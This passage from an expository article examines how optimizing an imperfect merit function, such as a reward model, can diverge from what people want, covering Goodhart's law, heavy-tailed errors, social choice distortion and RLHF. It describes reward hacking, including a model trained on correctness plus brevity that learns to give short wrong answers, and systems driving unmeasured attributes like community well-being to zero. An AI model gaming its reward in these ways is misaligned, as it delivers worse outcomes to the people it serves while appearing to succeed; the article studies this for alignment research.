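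If guest ratings never differed from the couple's valuations by more than half a point, the program's choice could be at most one point worse than the best hotel. It would be a full point worse if the couple valued one hotel at 8.5 and another at 7.5, guests rated both 8.0, and the program chose the second.

Errors that all options share do not affect the choice either, so if guests overrate every hotel by 2.0 to 2.5 points, the hotel with the highest rating is at most half a point worse than the best one.

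The bound also has a version without scores. If U and T disagree about the order of two options, those options differ by at most 2e in T. A system that only compares options, and is wrong only when one option is at most d better than the other, therefore loses at most d.

Knowing e is difficult because it has to cover every option the system might choose. People usually estimate it by checking U on a sample of ordinary options, but they can learn little about rare ones from such a sample. If they test 1,000 random options and find no large error, up to 0.3 percent of all options could still have one, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is 3,000 out of a million options. If U overrates some of these by enough, a system that looks for the highest score will find them.

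Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that no test of this kind is strict enough. In their model, the options are the points of a line segment, a square, or a cube of three or more dimensions. U and T vary continuously over these points and range from 0 to 1. U passes the test if the probability that it differs from T by more than a tolerance α at a randomly drawn point is less than β. However small α and β are, and whatever T is, some U passes the test and leads a strong enough optimizer to an option where T is lowest.

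We can construct such a U by copying T and adding a very narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst option. We then lower the original peaks by less than the tolerance, so that the spike is the highest point. If the spike is narrow enough, the tester will almost never land on it. Testing the worst option directly would rule out this U, but a different U could have its spike right next to that option, where the options are almost as bad.

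The theorem shows only that such functions exist. Cross and colleagues say that the function in their proof is not natural, and that they do not know how likely training is to produce anything like it. To calculate that, they would need an assumption about which functions training tends to produce. One candidate is that training tends to produce simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

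### One misplaced option in a thousand

A merit function can order almost every pair of options correctly and still lead a system to choose the worst one. Suppose T gives 1,000 options the values 1 to 1,000, and U ranks them in the same order except that it puts the worst option first. U then misorders only the 999 pairs that include that option, which is 0.2 percent of the 499,500 pairs, and Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.996. Someone who checked U on 100 random pairs would have an 82 percent chance of finding no mistake. But either kind of system would take the worst option when choosing among all 1,000.

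A system that considers only some of the options will usually miss the misplaced one and do well:

| Options considered, drawn at random | Chance that they include the misplaced one | Average value of the choice by T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 500.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 901 |
| 30 | 3% | 940 |
| 100 | 10% | 892 |
| 500 | 50% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

Considering more options improves the choice up to about thirty options and worsens it after that. Cross and colleagues suggest AI designs that limit how hard a system optimizes, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. A random choice from the ten options that U ranks highest would be worth 896.5 on average. This method requires only a ranking, so a system that can only compare options could use it too.

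The simplest theorem in the same paper generalizes this example. Suppose there is a finite set of options, U and T both range between 0 and 1, and the tester can guarantee that U equals T on all but a share β of the options. If T varies and no option is worth 1, a U that leads to the worst option can pass the test as soon as β allows one wrong value. The paper illustrates this with a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People value three of the four combinations at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth at 0 because the trains crash. U has the first three values right but gives the crash a 1.

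The theorem is different when some options are perfect and T takes at least three values. No score can exceed 1, so a U that leads only to the worst option must be wrong about every perfect option as well as the worst one. If 100 of 1,000 options are perfect, that makes 101 errors. Cross and colleagues are a little optimistic because of this, but much of the protection comes from how the theorem counts errors. Lowering a perfect option from 1 to 0.999 counts as one error, the same as raising a train crash from 0 to 1. The theorem about the spike ignores small differences, so it offers no such protection.

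### Specification error in place of noise

In these examples, U is roughly as bad as if an adversary had chosen it. In milder cases, the specification error may be random and unrelated to how good an option is. This is regressional Goodhart, one of the forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant list, and it has the same algebra as the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the hundred options in the earlier example have values by T with a standard deviation of 1. U adds an independent specification error with the same standard deviation, and the system knows U exactly. As before, the highest score averages 3.55 and the option that gets it is worth 1.77 on average, though now by T. The option's value by U equals its score, so there is no disappointment by that standard, but people get only half that much on average.

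Now suppose that the system's estimates of U also contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what further evaluation can achieve:

| Average for the chosen option | With noise | After evaluation removes the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated merit | 4.34 | 3.55 |
| True merit under U | 2.90 | 3.55 |
| Value by T | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| Part of the estimate due to noise | 1.45 | 0 |
| Part of the estimate due to specification error | 1.45 | 1.77 |
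| Regret by T | 1.06 | 0.73 |

Evaluation is worth having because it raises the chosen option's value under T from 1.45 to 1.77. But it also increases the specification error in that option, because a system that estimates U more accurately is better at finding whatever raises U, including errors in U itself.

Maier and colleagues divide errors in machine learning in a similar way. A trained system falls short of its stated objective because the model is too limited, the data are finite and the training is imperfect. More resources can reduce these errors, but not the specification error.

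### Light and heavy tails

With normal distributions, as in the example above, selecting harder for U always brings more T. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) showed that whether this holds depends on the tails of the error.

Suppose an option scores 10. The score might be 5 points of value plus 5 of error, or all 10 points might come from just one of them. If value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely as either lopsided split. If both follow the very heavy-tailed distribution that Denrell and colleagues used for luck, each lopsided split is nearly seven times as likely as the even one. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error.

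The next table gives the expected value of an option by T when those values follow a standard normal distribution.

| Score under U | Value by T if the error is normal | Value by T if the error is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

In the last column, weak selection helps, but strong selection loses nearly all of the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model optimization as keeping only the options that score above a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of T and that T has a finite mean.

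- **Heavy-tailed error.** The expected value by T falls back to the average of all the options. This requires an error that is "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The chance that T exceeds a high threshold must also shrink faster than the chance that the error does, by a factor that grows somewhat faster than the threshold itself.
- **Light-tailed error.** The expected value by T grows without limit. This requires that an error above t + 1 becomes vanishingly rare compared with an error above t as t increases, and that T has no upper limit.

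Heavy tails cause a system that only compares options to lose as much as one that uses scores, even though ranks have no extreme values, because both systems put the same options first. Compressing all the scores into the range from 0 to 1 would not help either, because it would leave the order unchanged.

Squeezing can help when a system weighs the score against something else. Language model training, for example, often combines a reward with a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward, with almost no penalty and almost no gain in T, by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous error. A bounded reward rules this out, although it may also hide differences that matter, such as those between very large financial losses.

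The weakest part of this analysis is assuming that the error is independent of T. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that a measure usually fails because it works in familiar situations but not in others. For example, smiles are good evidence of happiness until a system fills the world with lifelike figures that smile. Similarly, a good judge of research proposals may be useless against a proposal designed to manipulate the judge.

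If the error is independent of T, strong selection is never worse than picking at random. If the error depends on T, strong selection can be worse, even when the evaluator is unbiased and the errors are normal. Suppose half of the options are worth +1, and the evaluator scores them correctly. The other half are worth −1, and the evaluator's errors on them are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. With ten options of each kind, one of the options worth −1 gets the highest score 82 percent of the time.

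Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which T follows a standard normal distribution and only options worth between −1 and 1 have any error. The errors are normal with mean zero and vary more than T does. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues give the expected value of the selected options as zero in the limit, but it should be 1, because the best of the mediocre options need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. With either value, the gain from selection is limited even though the errors are light-tailed.

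Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The scores appeared to be light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. Other researchers have nevertheless found that training against reward models can lower the true quality of the outputs. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

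### Merit functions that reverse an order

A reward function is a merit function for an AI system's behavior, and reward hacking is what happens when a system raises its reward at the expense of what people wanted. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the definition in terms of policies, which are rules for how a system acts. U and T are a hackable pair if there are two policies for which

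expected U of the first < expected U of the second, and expected T of the first > expected T of the second.

The definition depends only on how the policies are ordered, not on how large the differences between them are or whether the system calculates them. A system that follows U would rank the second policy higher whether it only compares policies or estimates their values.

Li and colleagues study models that earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Suppose that careful work always produces a long answer, which is correct 90 percent of the time, and that a guess is always short and wrong. If each reward is worth one point, guessing earns 1 point on average and careful work earns 0.9. If people only want correct answers, the sum of the two rewards ranks the two policies in the wrong order. In one experiment, a small model had to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is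 divided by 21. It gave the right answer in 205 tokens after training for correctness alone, but a wrong answer in eight tokens after training on the sum of the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist when the options are finitely many policies, or all the policies that never act at random. When the options are all policies, including random ones, a pair that orders the policies differently is unhackable only if one of its reward functions is constant. Random policies make the condition this much stricter because the sizes of the gaps between outcomes then affect the order of the policies. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0 by T, and 10, 6 and 0 by U. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, but a coin flip between the best and worst is worth 5 by both, which is better than the middle outcome by T and worse by U.

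By this definition, nearly every imperfect reward function is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), find it too restrictive. If U and T rank two mediocre policies in opposite orders, the pair U and T is hackable even if no system would ever choose either policy. They ask instead whether maximizing U leads to a worse result, as measured by T, than some reference policy. The formal statement in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also requires U to be correlated with T under the reference policy, so that U is a reasonable thing to maximize.

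The two definitions give different results for the hundred options with a random specification error. U is hackable in the first sense because it puts many pairs in the wrong order. But it is not hackable in the second sense if the reference policy is to pick at random, because its top option is worth 1.77 on average and a random option is worth zero. The U that ranked the worst of 1,000 options first is hackable in both senses.

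### Merit functions that leave something out

Sometimes U is wrong in a predictable way because it omits things that are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with several attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. U includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise U.

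One example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The merit function U includes only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. The system raises the first two attributes equally and, once it has used up the spare resources, takes equally from the other two. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes reach 5. After that, U keeps rising, but the total falls, reaching 14.1 when diversity and well-being are at zero.

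Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every attribute missing from U ends up at its minimum. While any missing attribute is above its minimum, the system can reduce it to get more of an attribute that U includes. A system that only compares options would do the same, since each such trade increases U.

Whether this is bad depends on how people value the result. The paper's main theorem uses a condition called compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of value. If the condition holds, and a missing attribute can fall low enough, then maximizing U eventually pushes T below any level. This is guaranteed for every incomplete U only if the condition holds. If the system must leave the missing attributes as they are, a suitable U puts the remaining options in the same order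 as T, so the harm disappears.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm in a world where attributes can only fall so far. In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, but U includes only happiness. Maximizing U brings the sum to about 4.25, which is a gain for a world that started at 4 and a loss for one that started at 6. The condition holds in both worlds.

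The condition is too strong because it excludes any T with a lower limit. If we compress the totals in the same example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, every choice ranks the same against the alternatives as before, but the condition no longer holds. Since the choice depends only on order, a condition that can stop holding while the order stays the same does not explain why a choice is bad.

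Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute missing from U is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing U then eventually makes things worse than they are now, if the process converges. The condition depends only on how T ranks possible worlds, so any distortion of T that preserves the ranking leaves it unchanged. The recommendation system meets the condition because, if well-being were zero, the other three attributes could total at most 17.3, below the starting total of 18. Like the original theorem, the result doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

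Including every attribute does not solve the problem if U weighs them wrongly. Cross and colleagues study merit functions that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. They assume that the attributes have limits and that U and T are continuous. Maximizing such a U always leads to a world where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Depending on U, it can be any such world, including the one people like least. In the recommendation example, the least-liked such world has 10 points of one attribute and none of the others. Its total of 10 is lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out two attributes and weighing the others correctly.

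## Uncertain outcomes and differing people

When the outcome of each option is known, a merit function that ranks the options correctly leads to the right choice, no matter how wrong its numbers are. A correct ranking is not enough when an option could turn out in several ways, or when the people it affects disagree about what is good.

### Comparing gambles

As the earlier example of random policies showed, a merit function can rank three outcomes correctly but wrongly rank a coin flip between the best and the worst against the middle one. This can happen when U is the square root of T. If the outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10 by T, they are worth 0, 2 and 3.16 by U. The coin flip is then better than the certain middle outcome by T (5 against 4) but worse by U (1.58 against 2).

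The coin flip is better than the middle outcome when the gap between the middle and the best is larger than the gap between the worst and the middle. These gaps are 6 and 4 under T, so the coin flip is better, but 1.16 and 2 under U, so the middle outcome is better. A system that compares gambles by expected merit therefore needs a merit function that gets the relative sizes of the gaps right. The only changes to a merit function that never affect such a comparison are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

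The system does not have to report any numbers for this to matter. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's comparisons of gambles meet certain conditions, they agree with the expected value on some numerical scale. The comparisons must be complete and transitive, and must also satisfy:

- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
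- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that both gambles otherwise lead to the same result.

The choices determine the scale except for its zero and its unit. We could recover it by offering the system a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. A system that follows T switches to the gamble when p passes 0.4, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. A system that follows the square root of T switches at 0.63. If each question halves the remaining range, we can locate the switch to within a thousandth in ten questions.

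The choices of a comparison-only system that handles gambles consistently therefore show that the middle outcome is 40 percent of the way from the worst to the best, but not whether the best outcome is wonderful or merely the least awful. So the system still has the property the commenter described in the 2019 exchange.

### Better on average or better more often

The commenter's system predicts which of two choices is better according to U. When outcomes are uncertain, "better" could mean that a choice has higher expected merit or that it is more likely to turn out better. The commenter said that the top-ranked option is the best choice in expectation and that the runner-up beats it less often than chance. If the difference between the outcomes varies symmetrically around its average, as it does in the earlier examples with normal distributions, the choice with higher expected merit is also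 more likely to turn out better. Otherwise, one choice can have higher expected merit while the other is more likely to turn out better.

Suppose option A turns out 1 point better than option B in 99 percent of cases and 1,000 points worse in the other 1 percent. The expected difference is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01.

A system that picks the option more likely to turn out better will choose A, and its prediction will be correct 99 percent of the time. If people wanted the highest expected merit, choosing A is a specification error that comes from how the comparison is defined, even if U values every outcome correctly. A system that estimated each option's expected merit would not make this error.

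Picking the likelier winner can also give inconsistent advice. If the system faces a hundred independent choices like this one, it will pick A every time. But the chance of at least one loss is then 63 percent, and a single loss outweighs ninety-nine gains, so picking B every time is more likely to turn out better overall.

The rule can produce cycles even when the system knows all the probabilities. Suppose each of three options has three equally likely outcomes: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. If the outcomes are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Each option averages 5, so all three have the same expected merit.

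Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a similar problem in choosing between AI models. One model avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. The other answers two other questions slightly better, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model is better on two of the three questions, but the first is far better overall. They prove that no training method can always find the best model from data that show only which response to each question is better.

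How often people choose one response over another does not show how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often one option wins, so it would treat these two improvements as equally large.

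Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Participants said that naming a price made each judgment about 6 to 10 percent slower. A model trained on the prices predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This is a fairly weak test, since only the first model was trained to predict prices, and nobody actually had to pay.

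The theorem applies to comparisons between responses to the same question. Someone could also ask people whether they would rather fix the medical answer or polish the other two. Enough of these comparisons would reveal the relative sizes of the improvements, just as choices between gambles do.

### Pooling comparisons from different people

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons from many people, without telling it who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They prove that when people disagree, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by Borda count, or average win rate, if the model can give each option any score. That ranking can differ from a ranking by average value to people.

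Suppose ten guests compare the Orchard with two rooms at the Harbor, which are identical except that one has a balcony. Each guest compares every pair of options and always chooses the one they value more.

| Option | Value to each of six guests | Value to each of four guests | Average value | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Harbor with balcony | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 14 |
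| Harbor without balcony | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 4 |

The Orchard has the highest average value and beats each Harbor room by six votes to four. But the pooled ranking puts the Harbor room with a balcony first, because that room also wins all ten votes against the one without a balcony. The ranking is wrong even though the majority in every pair chose the option with the higher average value.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the Bradley-Terry model produces this ranking when it has enough data and every option can have its own score:

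1. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. If the prediction were too low, raising the option's score would improve the fit.
2. An option's predicted average win rate against the whole field rises with its score.
3. The option with the higher score therefore also has the higher actual win rate.

Halpern and colleagues point out that when a language model generates the options, it often words the same answer in several ways. The number of versions can affect which answer gets the highest score. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

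The Borda count uses only each option's percentile among a person's values. The six guests' preference for the Orchard over the balcony room is nine times as strong as their preference for having a balcony, but each preference counts as one vote per guest.

No other way of counting the votes can reliably fix this. If the six guests valued the Harbor rooms at 9 and 8 instead of 1 and 0, they would vote the same way. The balcony room would then have the highest average value, 9.4, and the Borda winner would be the best choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

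The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average value in some cases, such as when people's departures from each option's average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. The assumption of a shared distribution fails when a minority cares much more about one option than everyone else does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80 percent of users, because it wastes their time, and 20 points to the other 20 percent. It is worth 3.2 points on average, but it would lose a vote 80 to 20. However, the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences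 could be dangerous.

People can also influence the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the six guests who like the Orchard claimed to prefer the Harbor room without a balcony to the one with a balcony, the Orchard would win with a total of 12, against 10 for the room without a balcony and 8 for the room with one. With the values in the table, this lie would improve the average result, but if the six guests valued the Harbor rooms at 9 and 8, the lie would lower it.

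Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how hidden context affects reward models, using data in which some comparisons favored the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 percent of the time. A model trained only on the harm comparisons did so 4 percent of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

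They also trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of that range. This model preferred the harmful answer 13 percent of the time and recognized helpful answers with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. The disagreement in the data was useful information that a single score hid.

### How much value a ranking can lose

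Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions from individual preferences, use "distortion" to measure the loss from not knowing how strongly people feel. It is the largest possible value of

(average value of the best option) ÷ (average value of the chosen option),

taking the worst case over all the values that people might have. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options, a and b. Half of the voters prefer a and half prefer b, so the votes give no basis for choosing between them. Suppose the voting rule picks a. The voters who prefer a may be almost indifferent, valuing both options at about 0.5, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. The average value is then about 0.25 for a and 0.75 for b, so the rule has picked an option worth about a third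 as much as the other.

The loss can be much larger with more options. The table below gives the main results when voters rank m options and the rule uses only their rankings. In the last two rows, an option's distance from a voter in some space, such as a map of political opinions, measures how bad the option is for that voter. Distortion is then the chosen option's total distance from all voters divided by the lowest total for any option.

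| Assumption about people's values | Voting rule | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's values add up to 1 | Borda count | No upper limit |
| Each person's values add up to 1 | Best rule without randomness | Grows in proportion to m² |
| Each person's values add up to 1 | Best random rule | Grows in proportion to √m |
| Costs are distances | Best rule without randomness | 3 |
| Costs are distances | Best known random rule | At most 2.1248 |

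The Borda count can do so badly because it may pick everyone's second choice. Suppose half the voters rank four options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them D, B, C, A. The Borda count picks B. But if every voter values their favorite at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing, B is nearly worthless, while A and D are each worth about 0.5 on average.

Plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first-place votes, achieves the m² bound. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Its average value is therefore at least 1/m², while no option's average can exceed 1. With ten options, this guarantees only that the winner is worth at least a hundredth as much as the best option.

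Random rules can do better because they do not make the same mistake every time. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives one that matches the limit of √m up to a constant factor. When costs are distances, *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar and colleagues, 2023) brought the distortion of random rules below 2.753. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) lowered it to 2.1248, very close to the lower bound of 2.11264.

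The low figures for distances depend on the strong assumption that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must also like y fairly well. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) warns that a rule designed for distances may have very high distortion when people's values do not fit this pattern.

### When noise carries information

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people choose with some randomness, each following a Bradley-Terry model based on the values between 0 and 1 that they give the options. A person with a slight preference then picks the favored option only slightly more than half the time, so the pooled win rates carry some information about how strongly people feel.

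The best guarantee depends on q, the probability that a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ [4 × (q − ½)]

when there are many options. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound, given enough data. It chooses a lottery over responses that wins at least half of the time, on average, against any other response or lottery. The proof of its guarantee has three steps:

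1. The lottery wins at least half of the time against the response with the highest average value.
2. For a person who values two responses at u and v, the chance of choosing the one worth u exceeds one half by at most ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) × u/4 − (q − ½) × v. The bound replaces the curve of the Bradley-Terry model with straight lines.
3. After averaging over people and over the lottery, the bound cannot be negative, because of the first step. Rearranging it gives the formula above.

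For the Borda count, and so for a model trained to maximize a Bradley-Terry reward without limits, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this one:

| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees weaken as people choose more reliably, because if everyone always picks their favorite, people who barely care vote the same way as people who care a great deal. More reliable choices do make it easier to find out which option a single person prefers.

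An example based on the proof of the lower bound shows how this can hide the best option. Suppose q is 99 percent. About 19 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special response, while the majority picks it 39 percent of the time, so that response wins half of its comparisons overall. The other responses also win half of theirs, so nobody can identify the special one from the win rates. Yet its average value is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others.

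Reward-based training can do much worse when the model isn't allowed to depart far enough from its original behavior to give the top-scoring response. The model may then have to choose mainly between two other responses that people have rarely compared with each other. Their fitted scores mostly reflect how each did against the top response, so the scores can put the two in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), and can have no upper limit if the pairs people compare are chosen in certain unbalanced ways. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in both cases.

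These are worst cases, and knowing something about each user can improve the result. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that gives different responses to different groups and achieves Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons for training. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with the same lottery for everyone. If group membership is unrelated to what people prefer, the worst-case guarantee doesn't improve.

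### Whether people's values share a scale

Distortion compares the chosen option with the one that has the highest average value, which assumes that one person's points can be added to another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify this, because it leaves the unit of each person's scale undetermined. If the four guests who prefer the Harbor valued its rooms at 100 and 90 instead of 10 and 9, they would make the same choices, even between gambles. But the balcony room's average value would be 40.6, far above the Orchard's 6.

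This is a reason to use rankings, which avoid having to decide how much one person's point is worth in another's and keep anyone from gaining influence by stating larger numbers. Requiring everyone's values to add up to 1 also keeps larger numbers from adding influence, but it is a decision about how much each person's preferences should count. Prices raise the same question, since a dollar may matter less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation, which gives equal weight to people who care a lot about the answers and people who hardly care. They treat the developer's own preferences as the target, so they do not claim to have solved how to add up different people's values.

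The target may also be something other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first. They note that the Borda count tends to favor widely acceptable options over divisive ones, though critics say this rewards blandness. If the people who specified the merit function wanted broad acceptability, departing from the highest average value is not necessarily a specification error.

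But a single comparison from each person is not enough to find the fairer option either. Two responses will split the votes evenly whether everyone is indifferent between them or half of the people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the different types of people in the population.

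## Training AI models on ranks instead of scores

When a system picks one option from a list, only the order of the scores matters. Training changes how likely a model is to produce each output, and a larger reward usually causes a larger change, so two reward signals that rank all outputs the same way can produce different models. A model trained on ranks might suffer less from a wrong merit function than one trained on scores, which would be an exception to the commenter's claim that both kinds of system are equally exposed to its errors.

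### Why the size of a reward matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models to give answers that people like. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. The language model, or policy, then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model may be unreliable for answers unlike those in its training data, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

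Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy produces output y, and π(y) the probability after training. With reward r(y) and a penalty of strength b, training tries to maximize

average of r(y) − b × average of ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)),

where both averages are over the outputs of the trained model. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The best policy follows in three steps:

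1. Moving a little probability to output y changes the total at the rate r(y) − b × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) − b.
2. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every output. Otherwise, moving probability from an output with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total.
3. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) ÷ Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

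Suppose two answers start out equally likely, the reward model scores them 1 and 2, and b is 0.5. After training, the higher-scoring answer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Squaring the scores to get 1 and 4 keeps the order the same but makes the higher-scoring answer about 403 times as likely. Adding the same amount to both scores has no effect, because Z cancels it.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) also interprets RLHF as an exponential reweighting and argues that it can amplify the errors of a reward model that is misaligned with true quality.

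### What a cap on the reward does

The exponential makes very large errors dangerous. Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain worthless answer, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 3 and every other answer 0. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the worthless answer's weight by exp(30), or about ten trillion, so the trained model produces it almost every time. Any error larger than b × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4, would make this answer more likely than all the others combined.

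Now suppose the reward is the answer's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers. A win rate is between 0 and 1, so training can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(1/b), which is about 7 for b = 0.5 and 22,000 for b = 0.1. If the worthless answer beats every reference and ordinary answers win half the time, training with b = 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to theirs by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. If its starting probability is one in a million, it remains very rare. A cap like this is most useful against heavy-tailed specification errors.

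Replacing scores with ranks doesn't change which answer best-of-n selection picks, because the answer with the highest score also has the highest rank. But best-of-n already limits the effect of a high score, since it can only pick from the n candidates. Best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, however high its score.

A cap gives much less protection against a modest error that affects many answers. In the earlier knockout example, one answer in eight had a confident tone. Against plain references, those answers have a win rate of 0.75, and equally good plain ones 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.25/b):

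| Penalty strength b | Largest possible increase for any answer | Share of confident answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 19% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 64% |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | 95% |
| No penalty | No limit | 100% |

Training on win rates reduces the influence of large errors but can increase the influence of small, consistent ones. Suppose a reward model gives every confident answer an extra 0.01 points and otherwise scores all the answers the same. With b = 0.1, training on the scores multiplies the odds of a confident answer over a plain one by only 1.1. Training on win rates multiplies them by 148, because the confident answer wins every comparison with a plain one.

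### Early evidence of over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured how training against an imperfect reward model affects true quality. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score is the target T, and the proxy is the merit function U.

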